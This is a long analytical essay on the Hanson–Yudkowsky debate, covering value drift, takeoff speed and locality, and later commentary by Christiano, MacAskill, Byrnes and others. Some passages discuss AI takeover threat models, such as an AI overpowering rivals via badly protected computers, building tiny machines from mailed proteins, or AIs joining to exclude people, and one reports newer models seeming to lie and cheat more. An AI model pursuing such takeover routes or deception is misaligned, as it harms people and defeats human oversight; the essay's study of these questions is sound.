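In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023), Soares wrote that when he says AIs need human values, people often ask what is so special about them. He distinguished his narrow tastes, such as preferring vanilla ice cream to chocolate, from his broad wishes, such as hoping that everyone gets ice cream they enjoy and that alien minds get whatever satisfies aliens. He doesn't care whether AIs share his narrow tastes, but he wants them to share the broad wishes. They won't do so automatically, because those wishes are also products of human history. We may hope that an alien ant queen gets what she wants, but that doesn't mean she hopes the same for us.

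The argument is sound, and a subjectivist, a realist who doubts convergence, and Yudkowsky could all accept it. It shows that tolerance is a value someone has to pass on, but not how hard that is. One commenter suggested that people became broad-minded because they evolved among others whose help they needed, so AIs trained in groups where cooperation benefits them might learn tolerance easily.

Christiano objected in the comments that Soares was hiding the real dispute behind a claim nobody denies. He argued that because humans care at least slightly about what weaker creatures want, and are the only advanced minds anyone has observed, it was unreasonable to be nearly certain that an AI would not spare even a trillionth of its resources to let people live as they wish. He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50 percent. Soares replied that people with great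 power and little wisdom could ruin a species while granting its wishes, as teenagers might harm themselves if they could bind themselves forever to their current philosophies. Christiano thought this absurdly pessimistic, because someone who wants to help a creature and sees that it hates the proposed help can try something else.

Christiano and Soares disagree partly about what it means to help. Christiano's view is close to that of Hanson, who tends to take wants as they are, while Soares meant giving a creature what it would want if it were wiser. Even if Christiano is right, using a trillionth of the universe to save the people alive today would not make the rest of it any better.

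Christiano also thought that Hanson and the AI researcher Rich Sutton both accept that humans would be better off, by human standards, if human wants decided everything. In his summary, they still think people should not keep AIs as slaves for ever to secure this, because we would not want to be treated that way if the positions were reversed. If Christiano is right, Hanson's tolerance rests on a moral principle of fairness that does not follow from his habit of making deals.

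### How narrow is the target?

In "No Easy Eutopia", an essay in Forethought's *Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse ask how close an ordinary good future would come to the best one possible. They measure this with gambles, much as Christiano did, and call a future mostly great if it is better than a coin toss between extinction and the best future humanity could realistically reach.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's test case is a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people live happy, free lives around the Sun, without war or pollution, and animals hardly suffer. They listed ways in which this society, which many people would call close to perfect, could still fall far short. Its people might be wrong, without noticing, about whether happiness is all that matters, how to treat digital minds, or whether to fill other galaxies with life.

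How far a future falls short of the best possible one depends on how value grows with resources. Suppose twice the resources can always support twice the value. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of what is possible. A 1 in 100,000 chance of the best future would then be worth about 200,000 times as much as a guarantee of the ideal Milky Way. Many people will take this as a reason to doubt the assumption. MacAskill and Moorhouse also considered theories in which value has a ceiling, and found most of those demanding too. If good and bad things count separately towards a low ceiling, using one unit of resources in 10²² for something bad could spoil the result. They thought the few less demanding theories had serious problems too.

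Their conclusion supports Yudkowsky less than it first appears to. If the target is that narrow, a human future would usually miss it too, so keeping present values would be no protection. They counted keeping early twenty-first-century values as a possible catastrophe, alongside a drift into worthlessness. A future that achieves a tiny fraction of the value of the best possible one may still be wonderful. In a *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a participant warned against thinking of such futures as barren, since our own world without any suffering might also score close to zero. When Yudkowsky writes of a future without worth, he means something worse, such as one filled with paperclips or one experience repeated for ever.

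### Progress, or only change?

The main evidence that people can trust changes in values is that past changes seem to have been for the better. Most people today approve of how attitudes to slavery, democracy and the position of women have changed. But any sequence of changes would look like an improvement to people who hold the values it led to.

Suppose there are a hundred yes-or-no moral questions, and every century society reverses its answers to ten of them, chosen at random. People one century ago then disagree with us on 10 questions, people two centuries ago on about 18 (because a few answers have changed back), and people three centuries ago on about 24. History appears to be moving steadily towards our opinions, though nothing is guiding it. Looking ahead, each generation would see its descendants getting steadily worse. The relativists among the pebble sorters claim this has happened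 to them.

Forethought listed several causes of moral agreement that have nothing to do with truth. One powerful culture may have spread its views, as Britain did when it pressed other countries to abolish slavery. Industrial economies may reward liberal attitudes, in which case the trend towards them could end when human labour stops being valuable. People may also conform to avoid trouble. Under heavy pressure from the American government, for example, the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 after its president announced a revelation, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

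Whether there has been progress overall also depends on whose values are used to judge it. Someone who wants as many happy lives as possible could regret that American families shrank, because the United States would have over a billion people if women had kept having at least four children each. People now slaughter more than 70 billion land animals a year in factory farms, which did not exist in 1900. Groups that won better treatment mostly did so by protesting and organising. Farmed animals cannot do this, and companies could design digital minds that never complain.

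None of this proves that the abolition of slavery was a mere fashion. The pebble sorters' war ended because both sides recognized something about 1,957 that had always been true. Some moral changes are similar, as when a slaveholder learns that his beliefs about the people he owns are false. A change that people would accept after learning more is better evidence of progress than a change that merely happened.

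### The abbot's complaint

An abbot in 1250 might have thought that what mattered most was that people worship God properly, obey their superiors and die at peace with the Church. If he saw our world, he would be glad that few children die, but he would also see billions of people in other faiths or none, sex before marriage treated as normal, and moneylending as a respected profession. Forethought observed that the present would generally look even worse by the standards of extinct moralities than by those of living ones. Would the abbot be right to call our world a disaster?

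Part of his complaint depends on whether unbelievers really suffer for ever. If they do, our world is a disaster by almost anybody's standards, and if they don't, he can stop worrying about them without changing his values. The hard part is the disagreement that facts can't settle, such as a belief that obedience and rank are good in themselves.

A realist would say that either the abbot or modern people must be mistaken about that, and that living later doesn't make us right. A realist who expects informed minds to converge can add that we know more than he did, which counts somewhat in our favour. But the same argument favours our descendants over us, and a realist who uses it against the abbot should be ready to accept that.

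A simple subjectivist holds that our world is a disaster by the abbot's standard and an improvement by ours, and that there is no further question about who is right. On this view, the abbot would have had good reason to prevent our world, and we have good reason to be glad he failed. We likewise have good reason to prevent a future we would hate, even though its inhabitants will be glad if we fail.

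If what counts is what the abbot would think after long reflection, the answer depends on how he reflects. He may come to accept much of the modern world if he allows himself to question scripture, but he may not if he treats doubt as a sin. Forethought made the general point that people choose how much weight to give their first intuitions and how far they are willing to move from them, and that they need not choose alike.

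Yudkowsky can say both that the abbot was wrong and that we would be right to fear a paperclip maximiser. The abbot has a human brain, so his word "right" names roughly the same standard as ours, and with more knowledge he would have seen that obedience matters less than he thought. More knowledge would not change the machine's values. This distinction is the most attractive feature of Yudkowsky's view, but it holds only if people's values would largely agree after reflection. One reader who accepted most of his account complained that he had never really argued for that. If the abbot would still object after learning everything we know, he and we are using "right" for two different standards, and Yudkowsky has no neutral way to choose between them.

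Hanson's habit of looking for deals leads to the question of what the abbot could have done to get what he wanted, without judging the abbot's values. Medieval people did try to pay for influence over the future. Rich men left land to pay priests to sing masses for their souls forever. In England this lasted until 1547, when a Protestant government that thought such masses were superstition was in power, and Parliament abolished the foundations and gave their property to the king.

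## Are beliefs about takeoff speed and attitudes to value drift logically independent?

Someone can expect any kind of takeoff and hold any opinion about descendants with different values without contradicting themselves, so the two are logically independent. But a takeoff forecast can change how much an opinion about values matters in practice. People also tend to base both on the same ideas about economies or minds, which is why particular forecasts and attitudes often occur together.

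### Growth, drift and loss

People who argue about the long-term effects of AI often mix up three claims. The growth claim is about how fast machine intelligence will improve and whether one project will pull far ahead of the rest. The drift claim is about how far the values of future minds will move from ours. The loss claim is about how much worse the future would be if values moved that far.

Two claims are logically independent if each could be true or false whether or not the other is true. Describing possible worlds is enough to show this for takeoff speed and value drift. A Friendly AI that worked as Yudkowsky hoped could take over the world in a week and preserve human values forever, which would be a foom without drift. In Hanson's future without AI, no project takes the lead, but human values change until our descendants seem foreign to us.

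The amount of value drift someone expects also doesn't determine how bad they think it would be. Hanson expects a great deal of drift and is fairly relaxed about it, while Yudkowsky thinks that a mind with every human value except boredom could ruin everything. Someone who believes that present values are badly mistaken may regard the absence of drift as the disaster.

The speed of growth is even less closely related to whether the future would be a loss, because calling a future a loss is a value judgement about it, not a factual prediction. We cannot work out from a growth curve whether a universe that repeats one perfect experience is worth having.

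In *The Problem*, MIRI's introduction to the danger, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues including Yudkowsky (2025) argued that human-level AI would probably lead quickly to superintelligence, citing AlphaGo Zero's three days of practice. They argued separately that a superintelligence would probably pursue the wrong goals, and that building one with wrong goals would be lethal. A reader could accept the claim about speed and reject the one about goals. Whether an AI kills everyone is also a different question from whether the future is valuable. An AI might kill everyone and still build something Hanson would admire, or leave everyone alive in a universe Yudkowsky would call worthless.

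### Who has held which combination

| | Expects drifted values to waste most of the future | Is calm about minds with very different values |
|---|---|---|
| **Expects a fast, local takeoff** | Yudkowsky in 2008 | Yudkowsky in the 1990s |
| **Expects a slower or broader takeoff** | Christiano in 2018; Kulveit and colleagues in 2025 | Hanson |

People have held every position in the table. This doesn't prove that they are all consistent, because people can contradict themselves. But none of the positions contains an obvious contradiction, and the people who held them had thought about the subject for years.

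The young Yudkowsky is the clearest example of how a person's attitude to value drift can change while their takeoff forecast stays the same. In the 1990s he welcomed a runaway takeoff because he trusted a superintelligence to be moral, and he still expected a foom after he lost that trust. He had been calm about a strange AI because he expected it to be morally better than people, whereas Hanson can accept one that isn't.

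Christiano's place in the table depends on the date. In 2018 he defined a slow takeoff as one where world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, nearly four times the present pace, so even his "slow" takeoff was very fast by ordinary standards. Thomas Larsen cited this definition in *thomas larsen's shortform* when he complained that "fast" and "slow" takeoff are unclear and have several competing meanings. Christiano's 2018 guess that unaligned AIs would recover about a quarter of the lost value is much higher than Yudkowsky's would be, but it still means losing most of the future's value.

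By November 2026 Christiano sounded quite different about speed. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there was about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. His main short-term worry was that AI is automating its own development. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as seeing "very little chance" of a transition that looks smooth.

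This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 definition. At today's pace, world output grows by about 20 percent in four years. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and doubled output within the following year, no four-year doubling would have come first. The old forecast could still be right if superintelligence took years to change the economy, or if it did not arrive by 2027, which was given a two-in-three chance. Mowshowitz thought that, apart from the timing, Christiano's picture was remarkably close to one he might have given in 2016.

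Christiano came to expect a much faster takeoff but still cared about who gets to decide. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reported that in lectures in Toronto that month, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. Christiano said that even if nobody died, a takeover would end human "sovereignty and self-determination". In 2018 he had also wanted people to keep the final choice.

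Kulveit and colleagues, who fear a gradual loss of human influence, now fill his old place in the table more securely.

### What speed changes

The speed of a takeoff affects how much values drift within one lifetime. Hanson assumes that culture changes at roughly the pace of the economy. World output now doubles about every fifteen years, so someone who lives to eighty sees about five doublings and the change in values that accompanies them. If output doubled every month, as Hanson forecast for the em era, five doublings would take five months, and on his assumption a person could see a lifetime's change in values in that time. Only ems or other new kinds of minds could come close to that pace.

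The timing of a loss matters a great deal to someone who cares mainly about people alive today. It also matters to anyone who gives less weight to later events. At the 2.5 percent annual discount rate that Hanson derived from natural selection in 2008, a loss ten years from now counts for 78 percent of its size, and the same loss two centuries from now counts for 0.7 percent. Someone who gives every century equal weight should see almost no difference between the two.

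In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting, argues that the real disagreement about AI is over speed. She notes that even people who worry little about AI now expect human-level systems soon, but she suspects that they expect those systems to change the physical world slowly. She asks readers to suppose that by 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists in fields such as batteries, robotics and spacecraft, and to estimate how many years of progress, at the old human pace, each calendar year would then bring.

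On the fast view, AI spends some months improving itself, then produces centuries' worth of inventions within months, weeks or even days. On the slow view, people or AIs must also automate the factories, so progress speeds up more gradually, but the world is still unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that most sceptics don't expect anything that deserves to be called a takeoff.

She concluded that this one question "underlies a huge range of disagreements". If a six-month lead in AI brings a centuries-long lead in weapons, the leader can impose its will on everyone else. If AIs can easily design a plague and survive without people, misaligned ones could wipe us out.

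This explains a lot about who fears a takeover, but less about attitudes to descendants. Hanson fits the explanation poorly, since he forecast an economy that doubles every month and was not alarmed by what it would do to our values.

### What locality changes

A local takeoff leads to a future shaped by one set of values, while a broad one may lead to a future shaped by many. Suppose each powerful AI independently has a 10 percent chance of having values we would call good. If one AI takes over, there is a 10 percent chance that an AI with good values controls everything. If twenty AIs share the universe equally, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one has good values, but on average AIs with good values still control only 10 percent of the resources.

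Whether the broad takeoff is better then depends on what extra resources are worth. Someone who thinks twice the galaxies can hold twice the value should be indifferent, as long as the AIs don't fight. Someone who thinks a twentieth of the universe can hold most of what is worth having should strongly prefer twenty AIs. But the AIs' chances of having good values may not be independent. Companies train their models by similar methods on much the same writing, so twenty AIs could easily share one flaw. Competition might also eliminate those with good values.

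A local takeoff can also lock in values that no AI chose. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) listed AI takeover, concentration of power and value lock-in as separate challenges. If the leading AI obeyed its owners perfectly, a few people could impose their opinions on everyone who came later, even though nothing had gone wrong with the AI's values.

Both the speed and the locality of a takeoff affect whether older minds keep their rights. Locality mattered more to Hanson, whose argument relied on AIs needing the law to deal with one another, than to Yudkowsky, who expected that even many AIs would join together to exclude people. Speed matters because courts can take years to decide a hard case, so a takeoff of a few months would be over before any judge had ruled on, for example, whether AIs must honour a pension.

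### When the forecast changes the stakes

Invented numbers, which belong to neither man, show how these links work. Let 1 be the worth of the best future that people could realistically reach, and 0 the worth of an empty universe. Assume that values drift, and let *p* be the chance of a local takeoff. The expected worth of the future is

*p* × (worth after a local takeoff) + (1 − *p*) × (worth after a broad takeoff)

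| Worth after a local takeoff | Worth after a broad takeoff | Expected worth if *p* = 0.05 | Expected worth if *p* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.32 | 0.62 |

For someone who thinks a drifted future is worth almost nothing in either case, *p* makes no difference. For someone who thinks many competing minds would produce a richer world than one strange ruler, raising *p* from 0.05 to 0.8 cuts the expected worth by nearly half. The last row describes someone who thinks rivals with drifted values would waste more by racing one another to the stars than a single ruler would. That person should be pleased to learn that a local takeoff is likely. So whether a forecast of foom is bad news, good news or irrelevant depends on judgements separate from the forecast.

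The calculation assumes drift is certain. If it isn't, the forecast can matter even to someone who considers every drifted future nearly worthless. In a gradual takeoff, developers can release a flawed AI, watch how it fails and correct the next one, whereas a sudden takeoff may allow only one attempt. Suppose values drift with probability 0.9 after a local takeoff and 0.5 after a broad one, and that a future without drift is worth 1 and a drifted one 0.01. A local takeoff is then worth about 0.11 on average and a broad one about 0.51. Raising *p* from 0.05 to 0.8 lowers the expected worth from about 0.49 to 0.19.

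This may be the most important practical link between the two subjects, and it depends on whether a gradual takeoff makes drift less likely. People may correct each failure they notice and still hand over a little more control every year, until they can no longer correct failures. Hanson himself thinks values will drift far in a broad takeoff. Someone who accepts that, and agrees with Yudkowsky about how much would be lost, should set both probabilities at 0.9 or higher, in which case the speed of the takeoff again stops mattering.

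### Foom and Doom

A shared premise can also link growth and drift, as in two essays by Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that would learn as brains do. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes 2025) defended a sudden local takeoff. Byrnes estimated that more than 95 percent of people in AI safety instead expected large language models to improve smoothly all the way to superintelligence. His premise was that these models will never get that far. He expects somebody to replace them with a simpler and much more powerful learning method, like the one in the human cortex.

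Byrnes's evidence is that eight billion copies of roughly one brain design can learn almost anything. A person can learn to fly a new kind of remote-controlled robot, for example, without any change to that design. Byrnes guessed that the new method would need about one gaming graphics card to train a mind of human ability. Once the method first looked impressive, getting to superintelligence might take 30 person-years of research or less, and at most two calendar years. He contrasted this with AI 2027, a well-known scenario by other forecasters, in which the same step takes millions of person-years.

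This does not require self-improvement. Byrnes thought Yudkowsky had overemphasized AI doing AI research, because by the time an AI is that good at research, "we're already after the critical and controversial part".

Yudkowsky expected the takeoff to be local because the new AI would find opportunities that weaker minds had missed, such as badly protected computers. He considered whether several intermediate generations of AI might use these up first, but argued that at least one step between generations would still be large enough for the newer AI to overpower everything before it.

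The second essay, *Foom & Doom 2*, uses the same premise to predict what such an AI would want. Byrnes argued that language models behave fairly well mostly because they learned to continue human writing and picked up human habits in the process. An AI that learns like a brain would get its desires from a reward signal and treat what people do only as information. Similarly, someone without social instincts who sees Ahmed queueing for ice cream learns that queueing gets you ice cream, but doesn't come to feel that they ought to queue. Byrnes therefore expects callous AIs unless researchers can write a reward signal that makes kindness desirable in itself, which nobody yet knows how to do.

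One premise supports both forecasts, but by separate arguments. If somebody wrote the right reward signal, the takeoff could be just as sudden and the AI could still be kind. A gradual takeoff would not reassure Byrnes if rewards for success came to shape language models more than human writing does. He had already noticed that newer models, which were trained more on such rewards, seemed to lie and cheat more.

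He also disagrees with Yudkowsky about how hard it is to give an AI good values, and lists the narrowness of the target as one of three reasons. So he shares Yudkowsky's forecast of a foom but is less pessimistic on a question close to the fragility of value.

The premise looks weaker than it did in June 2025, because language models have since taken on a growing share of AI research. Byrnes wrote at the time that people would soon find out whether he was right. In a note added in July 2026, he replied to people who cite the many small improvements in language models, the kind of evidence Hanson relies on. He argued that those improvements come largely from the models' dependence on data and computing power, which a brain-like method would not share.

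### Why people hold them as a pair

Hanson's and Yudkowsky's background ideas can influence both their takeoff forecasts and their attitudes to value drift. An economist who studies how inventions spread has reason to expect a broad takeoff. Economics also teaches that people who want different things can both gain from trade, which makes strange minds less alarming. Someone who thinks about the design of minds may expect one good design to leap ahead, and may also notice how many possible minds would want nothing that we want.

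These connections are natural but not logically necessary. An economist can believe that one firm will corner a market, and economics doesn't show that the goods AIs exchange would be worth producing. The young Yudkowsky was also interested in the design of minds, but his conclusion about their values was the opposite of his later one.

Fear and hope can also connect the two opinions. Someone horrified by the thought of alien descendants may search harder for evidence that they are coming soon, while someone excited by it may be too ready to believe in a gentle takeoff.

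Cases in which somebody changed one of the two opinions are more informative. Yudkowsky reversed his view of what an AI would value but kept his forecast, which suggests that he had not chosen the forecast to suit his feelings about the result. Christiano's move to a faster forecast is a weaker test, because he was already worried and so had no reason to change his attitude.

People often treat the two views as a package. Byrnes described foom and doom as a single scenario that people commonly discussed ten or twenty years ago, and that most alignment researchers now think is extremely unlikely or already refuted. Several years of gradual progress count against a sudden takeoff, but they aren't evidence about whether a world run by AIs with strange values would be worth much. Someone who stops expecting a sudden takeoff still has to answer that second question.

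In a November 2026 conversation, the AI researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil treated the pace of AI progress and the values of future AIs as separate questions. Patel (2026) reported in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance, and Kokotajlo more than 50 percent, to an intelligence explosion that makes AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. They also disagreed about how well such AIs would treat people, and whether the fairly good behaviour of current models is evidence about that. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but accepting his forecast doesn't settle what values AIs will have by then.

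## What have the two men and their readers since called the real source of the disagreement?

Hanson and Yudkowsky have never agreed on why they disagree. In 2008 Yudkowsky thought that Hanson refused to look inside minds, and Hanson thought that Yudkowsky relied on untested ideas. By 2012 Yudkowsky also suspected Hanson of approving of the competitive future he forecast, and by 2023 Hanson attributed much of the alarm about AI to fear of strange descendants. Outside readers have mostly pointed to a difference in method. Some of these explanations describe arguments that anyone can check, while others guess at motives, which don't settle who is right.

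### Minds as closed boxes

In "True Sources of Disagreement", posted on 8 December 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that each side in a lasting dispute has to find the sources of its own beliefs, because it is very hard to see into someone else's head. The day before, he had worn himself out on a walk asking himself why he thought large insights would solve much of AI. He still guessed at the source of Hanson's beliefs. He wrote that Hanson's forecasts contained "little black boxes" that behaved like people but cost less to make, and that Hanson never opened the boxes to make the brains inside bigger or redesign them.

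Yudkowsky thought this left out the most important part, because having more minds is not the same as having better ones. He argued that ten thousand researchers cannot do in one year what a hundred researchers do in a hundred years, and that four chimpanzees cannot match one human, even though together they have as much brain as a human does.

Yudkowsky's main evidence was Hanson's paper "Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence", which models an economy where computers can do human work. Yudkowsky complained that workers in the model get cheaper as chips improve but never think faster than people. Hanson answered that he had discussed communities of fast ems (brain emulations) elsewhere. He added that economists' simplest models use one number for labour, which combines the number of workers with their hours, speed of thought and training, and that a model counting only speed would leave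 out just as much.

Yudkowsky replied that someone whose chips become a hundred times faster can run the same researchers a hundred times as fast, run a hundred times as many, or choose a mixture. They will choose whatever produces the most research, so the gain must be at least as large as the gain from speed alone. Hanson accepted that a model could treat the speed of researchers separately. Yudkowsky had therefore found a real gap in the model, which also left out minds cleverer than humans. Filling the gap would make growth faster, but it would not show that one project gets all the fast minds, the claim Hanson mainly doubted.

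### Untested ideas

Hanson said he preferred concepts that hundreds of researchers had spent decades comparing with data. In "Underconstrained Abstractions", Yudkowsky questioned how much that testing had achieved. One well-known growth model treats new ideas as combinations of old ones, which multiply so fast that there are more ideas than people to explore them. The model's growth predictions use only that conclusion, so data that fit them do not show that people get ideas by combining old ones. Hanson answered that he asked only that experts had examined a concept and found it useful, which is a lower standard than proof.

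Yudkowsky's central concept, optimisation, also had gaps. He counted evolution as an optimisation process because each success affects what comes next, whereas a star that burns brighter has no effect on the next star. Kaj Sotala, who summarised the debate for the e-book, objected that stars also form gradually out of what earlier processes left behind, and thought the distinction needed a more rigorous explanation. Hanson expected years of criticism to remove flaws of this kind.

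Yudkowsky suspected that Hanson was applying his standard unevenly. Both men had modelled economies nobody had seen, and Yudkowsky thought his simple model of researchers who run on their own chips was at least as well grounded as Hanson's. Hanson said that most of the blog's readers could not judge this and that growth specialists should, and he suggested his colleague Garrett Jones. Yudkowsky asked whether Jones had already heard Hanson's side, and Hanson admitted that Jones had seen his paper and liked it. He offered to forward Jones's reply to one of Yudkowsky's posts. Yudkowsky wrote that the email "looks fine", and the printed comments end there, without Jones's opinion.

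Hanson's other diagnosis, in "Wrapping Up", was that Yudkowsky lacked evidence for a dense run of powerful insights into AI design. Yudkowsky had said in another exchange that whether such insights exist is a separate question from whether anyone is likely to find them soon. On both questions the two men were arguing about evidence. But Hanson also remarked that the scenario was "quite flattering to Einstein wannabes". This is a guess at a motive, and it doesn't show that the forecast is wrong.

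Hanson seems to have made a similar guess before the main debate. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post *The Rhythm of Disagreement*, someone who is almost certainly Hanson called the pattern of Yudkowsky's disagreements "tribal". The commenter said that when people rejected views Yudkowsky was committed to, he thought less of the people and not of the views, and that he took disagreement more seriously from people who had already agreed with him on key topics and impressed him technically. Yudkowsky asked how else he should decide whom to trust. That is a fair question, because judging people by their answers to other questions can be either group loyalty or good sense, and the pattern alone doesn't show which.

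### The lottery ticket

On 9 December Yudkowsky tried to explain why his forecast sounded much wilder to other people than it did to him. He thought that people give too much attention to the range between a week and a century because they live on that timescale. He compared this to a man who puts his chance of winning a lottery at fifty-fifty because he will either win or not. Telling this man that he will lose sounds like a bold prediction only because he has given one combination of numbers far too much attention. On Yudkowsky's view, it likewise takes little evidence to predict that an AI's rise will take less than a week or more than a century.

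Unlike a lottery, however, the speed of AI has no known odds. Yudkowsky mentioned a scale that runs from the Planck time, the shortest time that physicists usually consider meaningful, to the age of the universe. It covers about 61 powers of ten, and the range from a week to a century takes up fewer than four of them, or about 6 percent. But nobody should spread their expectations evenly over this scale, because more than half of it consists of times too short for a 2008 processor to complete a single step. Yudkowsky called this a naive version of his argument, and it does not shift the burden of proof to Hanson.

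### "The one true analogy"

In June 2012 Yudkowsky complained on LessWrong about people who argue that because X is like Y, and Y did Z, X will do Z. He wrote that everyone has a favourite comparison and refuses to give it up. Hanson's was the farming and industrial revolutions, which led him to expect many AIs competing in an economy where living standards fall towards the bare minimum. Yudkowsky wrote that Hanson considered this future "so absolutely inevitable and consonant with The Way Things Should Be" that it was not worth fighting. He preferred talking to Nick Bostrom, because they could propose a particular step and discuss how it would work.

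In "Foom Debate, Again" (February 2013), Hanson quoted the passage and wrote that it did not describe his position well. He denied that any natural law required the next great change to resemble the earlier ones. He took the arrival of humans, farming and industry as a "useful, if weak" guide to how often such changes happen and how widely people share the gains. He argued that dozens of new factors had affected growth over the last few million years, but growth had sped up suddenly and lastingly only three times. An AI's ability to redesign itself would be one more factor, so without some special reason to expect otherwise, he thought it unlikely to produce a foom.

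Hanson also thought the gains had become more equal with each transition. By his earlier estimates, which Sotala reports, everyone now alive descends from only a few thousand early humans. Invading farmers made up between a fifth and a half of the population where they settled. Western Europe started the Industrial Revolution, but its share of the world's population fell from about 18 percent in 1500 to 4 percent in 2007. Hanson acknowledged that Europeans gained much more in wealth than in numbers, so the trend towards equality depends partly on whether one counts wealth or population.

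Hanson's reply addresses the charge that he relied on a single analogy, and he was right that Yudkowsky had exaggerated. He did not answer the charge that he thought the future should be competitive, though there was little evidence for it in 2012. In 2008 he had described the race for the stars without praising it or warning against it. Yudkowsky described Hanson's attitude more accurately when he said that Hanson did not think the competitive future worth fighting, since Hanson had shown little interest in preventing it.

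### How outsiders read the book

The Swedish statistician Olle Häggström (2013), in *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate*, thought the two men reasoned differently. Hanson extends past trends, whereas Yudkowsky works out how the parts of a process behave and deduces what they will do together. This fits the posts well and explains why each man found the other's evidence irrelevant. Häggström leaned towards Yudkowsky but said he did not know who was right.

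Häggström criticised both methods. He thought Hanson's three past jumps in growth were too few for a statistician to trust, especially without a good account of what caused them. Yudkowsky had imagined two observers, one a caricature of Hanson, arguing about what the newly arrived humans might be able to do with language. He meant the dialogue to show that unprecedented things do happen. Häggström enjoyed it, but it reminded him of cranks who point out that people laughed at Galileo too. Although surprising things have happened before, most predicted surprises do not happen.

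Häggström also doubted Hanson and Yudkowsky's belief that a lasting disagreement proves somebody irrational. Aumann's theorem applies only to people who start from the same prior, meaning the probabilities they would assign before seeing any evidence. Since nobody has shown which prior is correct, two rational people could start from different ones and go on disagreeing. Hanson and Yudkowsky may therefore have been looking for irrationality when both were rational.

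Bryan Caplan wrote on Econlib that the debate "comes down to fallbacks", the assumptions people return to when the evidence runs out. He gave Yudkowsky's as "This time it's different" and his own as "I'll believe it when I see it". He argued that clever people who spend their lives studying intelligence do not become cleverer, and that self-reinforcing processes eventually level off. Several readers answered that people cannot rewrite their brains, and that a process can level off far above the human level. Caplan was describing his own disagreement with Yudkowsky more than Hanson's, because Hanson expected machines to surpass people and doubted only that one project would do it alone.

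Sotala's account came closest to Hanson's own view of the dispute, and presented locality as the point on which the two men differed most. In one exchange he reported, Hanson argued that an AI would struggle to build the equipment for a takeover in secret. Yudkowsky replied that it might only need to order some proteins by post and use them to build tiny machines that build others. Hanson said his point was how much cleverness this assumed, since such an AI would turn a few proteins into an industry stronger than the rest of the world's.

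Sotala added a formula from computing, Amdahl's law, which shows why dependence on outsiders matters. If a fraction *f* of a group's work gets *n* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*)

Häggström supposed that writing takes 2 percent of a research team's effort, while the thinking inside an AI's "brain" might account for 90 percent of its research. He asked why a better AI should lead to an explosion and a better word processor to nothing, if each eventually runs into the part it cannot improve. The formula helps to answer this, because it shows that an infinitely fast word processor would speed up the team by about 2 percent, while infinitely fast thinking would speed up the AI's research tenfold. But a tenfold gain is nowhere near enough to overtake the world. A millionfold gain would require the AI to do all but a millionth of the work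 itself. Yudkowsky's forecast therefore depends on an AI also taking over the outside work, including the laboratories and factories.

### From the forecast to the fear

Hanson went on arguing about growth for several years after the book. In a 2014 post mentioned in LessWrong's guide to the debate, written the year Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out, he said he still could not see how one small project could improve software faster than everyone else put together, since any feedback that helped the project would help its rivals nearly as much. He thought of intelligence as average ability across many mental tasks, each of which needs its own good parts, so no single improvement could raise all of it. He suggested that someone in the year 1000 who heard that industry was coming might have pictured a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in the town square. In a 2019 conversation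 with AI Impacts, he thought the AI boom of the time looked much like earlier ones, but it has since gone far beyond them.

Hanson's explanation of the other side then changed. *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk*, a post on LessWrong, quotes him comparing worries about AI with worries about admitting too many foreigners or letting the young question inherited traditions. He called deep fears of long-term change reasonable, but some readers said the comparison misrepresented their fears. In April 2023 he wrote *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, which treats a foom as similar to the drift he expects anyway. That month he also wrote *What Are Reasonable AI Fears* for Quillette, attributing such fears to a mixture of prejudice against metal minds and fear of change, made worse by ignorance of what future AIs will be like.

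Hanson had tried a psychological explanation once before. On 9 December 2008 he cited research showing that people react more strongly to harm when a person caused it, and suggested that they would therefore worry too much about evil aliens and too little about accidents. Yudkowsky agreed, saying that people kept asking him about terrorists who might build an AI when he wanted them to see how well-meaning projects go wrong. The bias therefore hindered Yudkowsky's argument as much as it helped.

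The pattern of opinions that Hanson offered as evidence for the 2023 explanation could also have other causes. Readers of LessWrong's *[Linkpost] What are reasonable AI fears* argued that many people who tell pollsters they fear AI expect a slow takeoff, so a foom can't be their only reason. Readers also disagreed over whether builders can choose an AI's values at all. One accepted Yudkowsky's view that current technology does not allow it, and another thought GPT-4 showed that people had roughly managed it. That is a factual question, which their feelings about machines can't settle.

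Yudkowsky's history also counts against the explanation that he simply dislikes strange minds, because he looked forward to a superintelligence in the 1990s. He and Soares have written that they care about minds in general. Hanson was evidently not persuaded, since he published a post called "Don't Other AIs" in September 2026.

Mowshowitz is a harder case, because he admitted some partiality when he talked to Hanson in 2023. But in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he accepts the book's thesis with one change, adding "probably" before "dies". That thesis is a forecast about what present methods would produce, so someone who would be delighted by strange descendants could share it and still have good reason to be frightened.

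Other observers have also separated the forecast from the attitude. Richard Hanania, in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, noted that Hanson too predicts that artificial life will rule the Earth and be unlike us. He still found Hanson much more optimistic than Yudkowsky, because Hanson did not say this was bound to happen in our lifetimes and expected the machines to have something in common with us. The point about timing has become much less reassuring as AI has taken on a growing share of AI research. Carlsmith found parts of Hanson's criticism implausible, but thought it pointed at "a real discomfort" with how much control over future values some people want.

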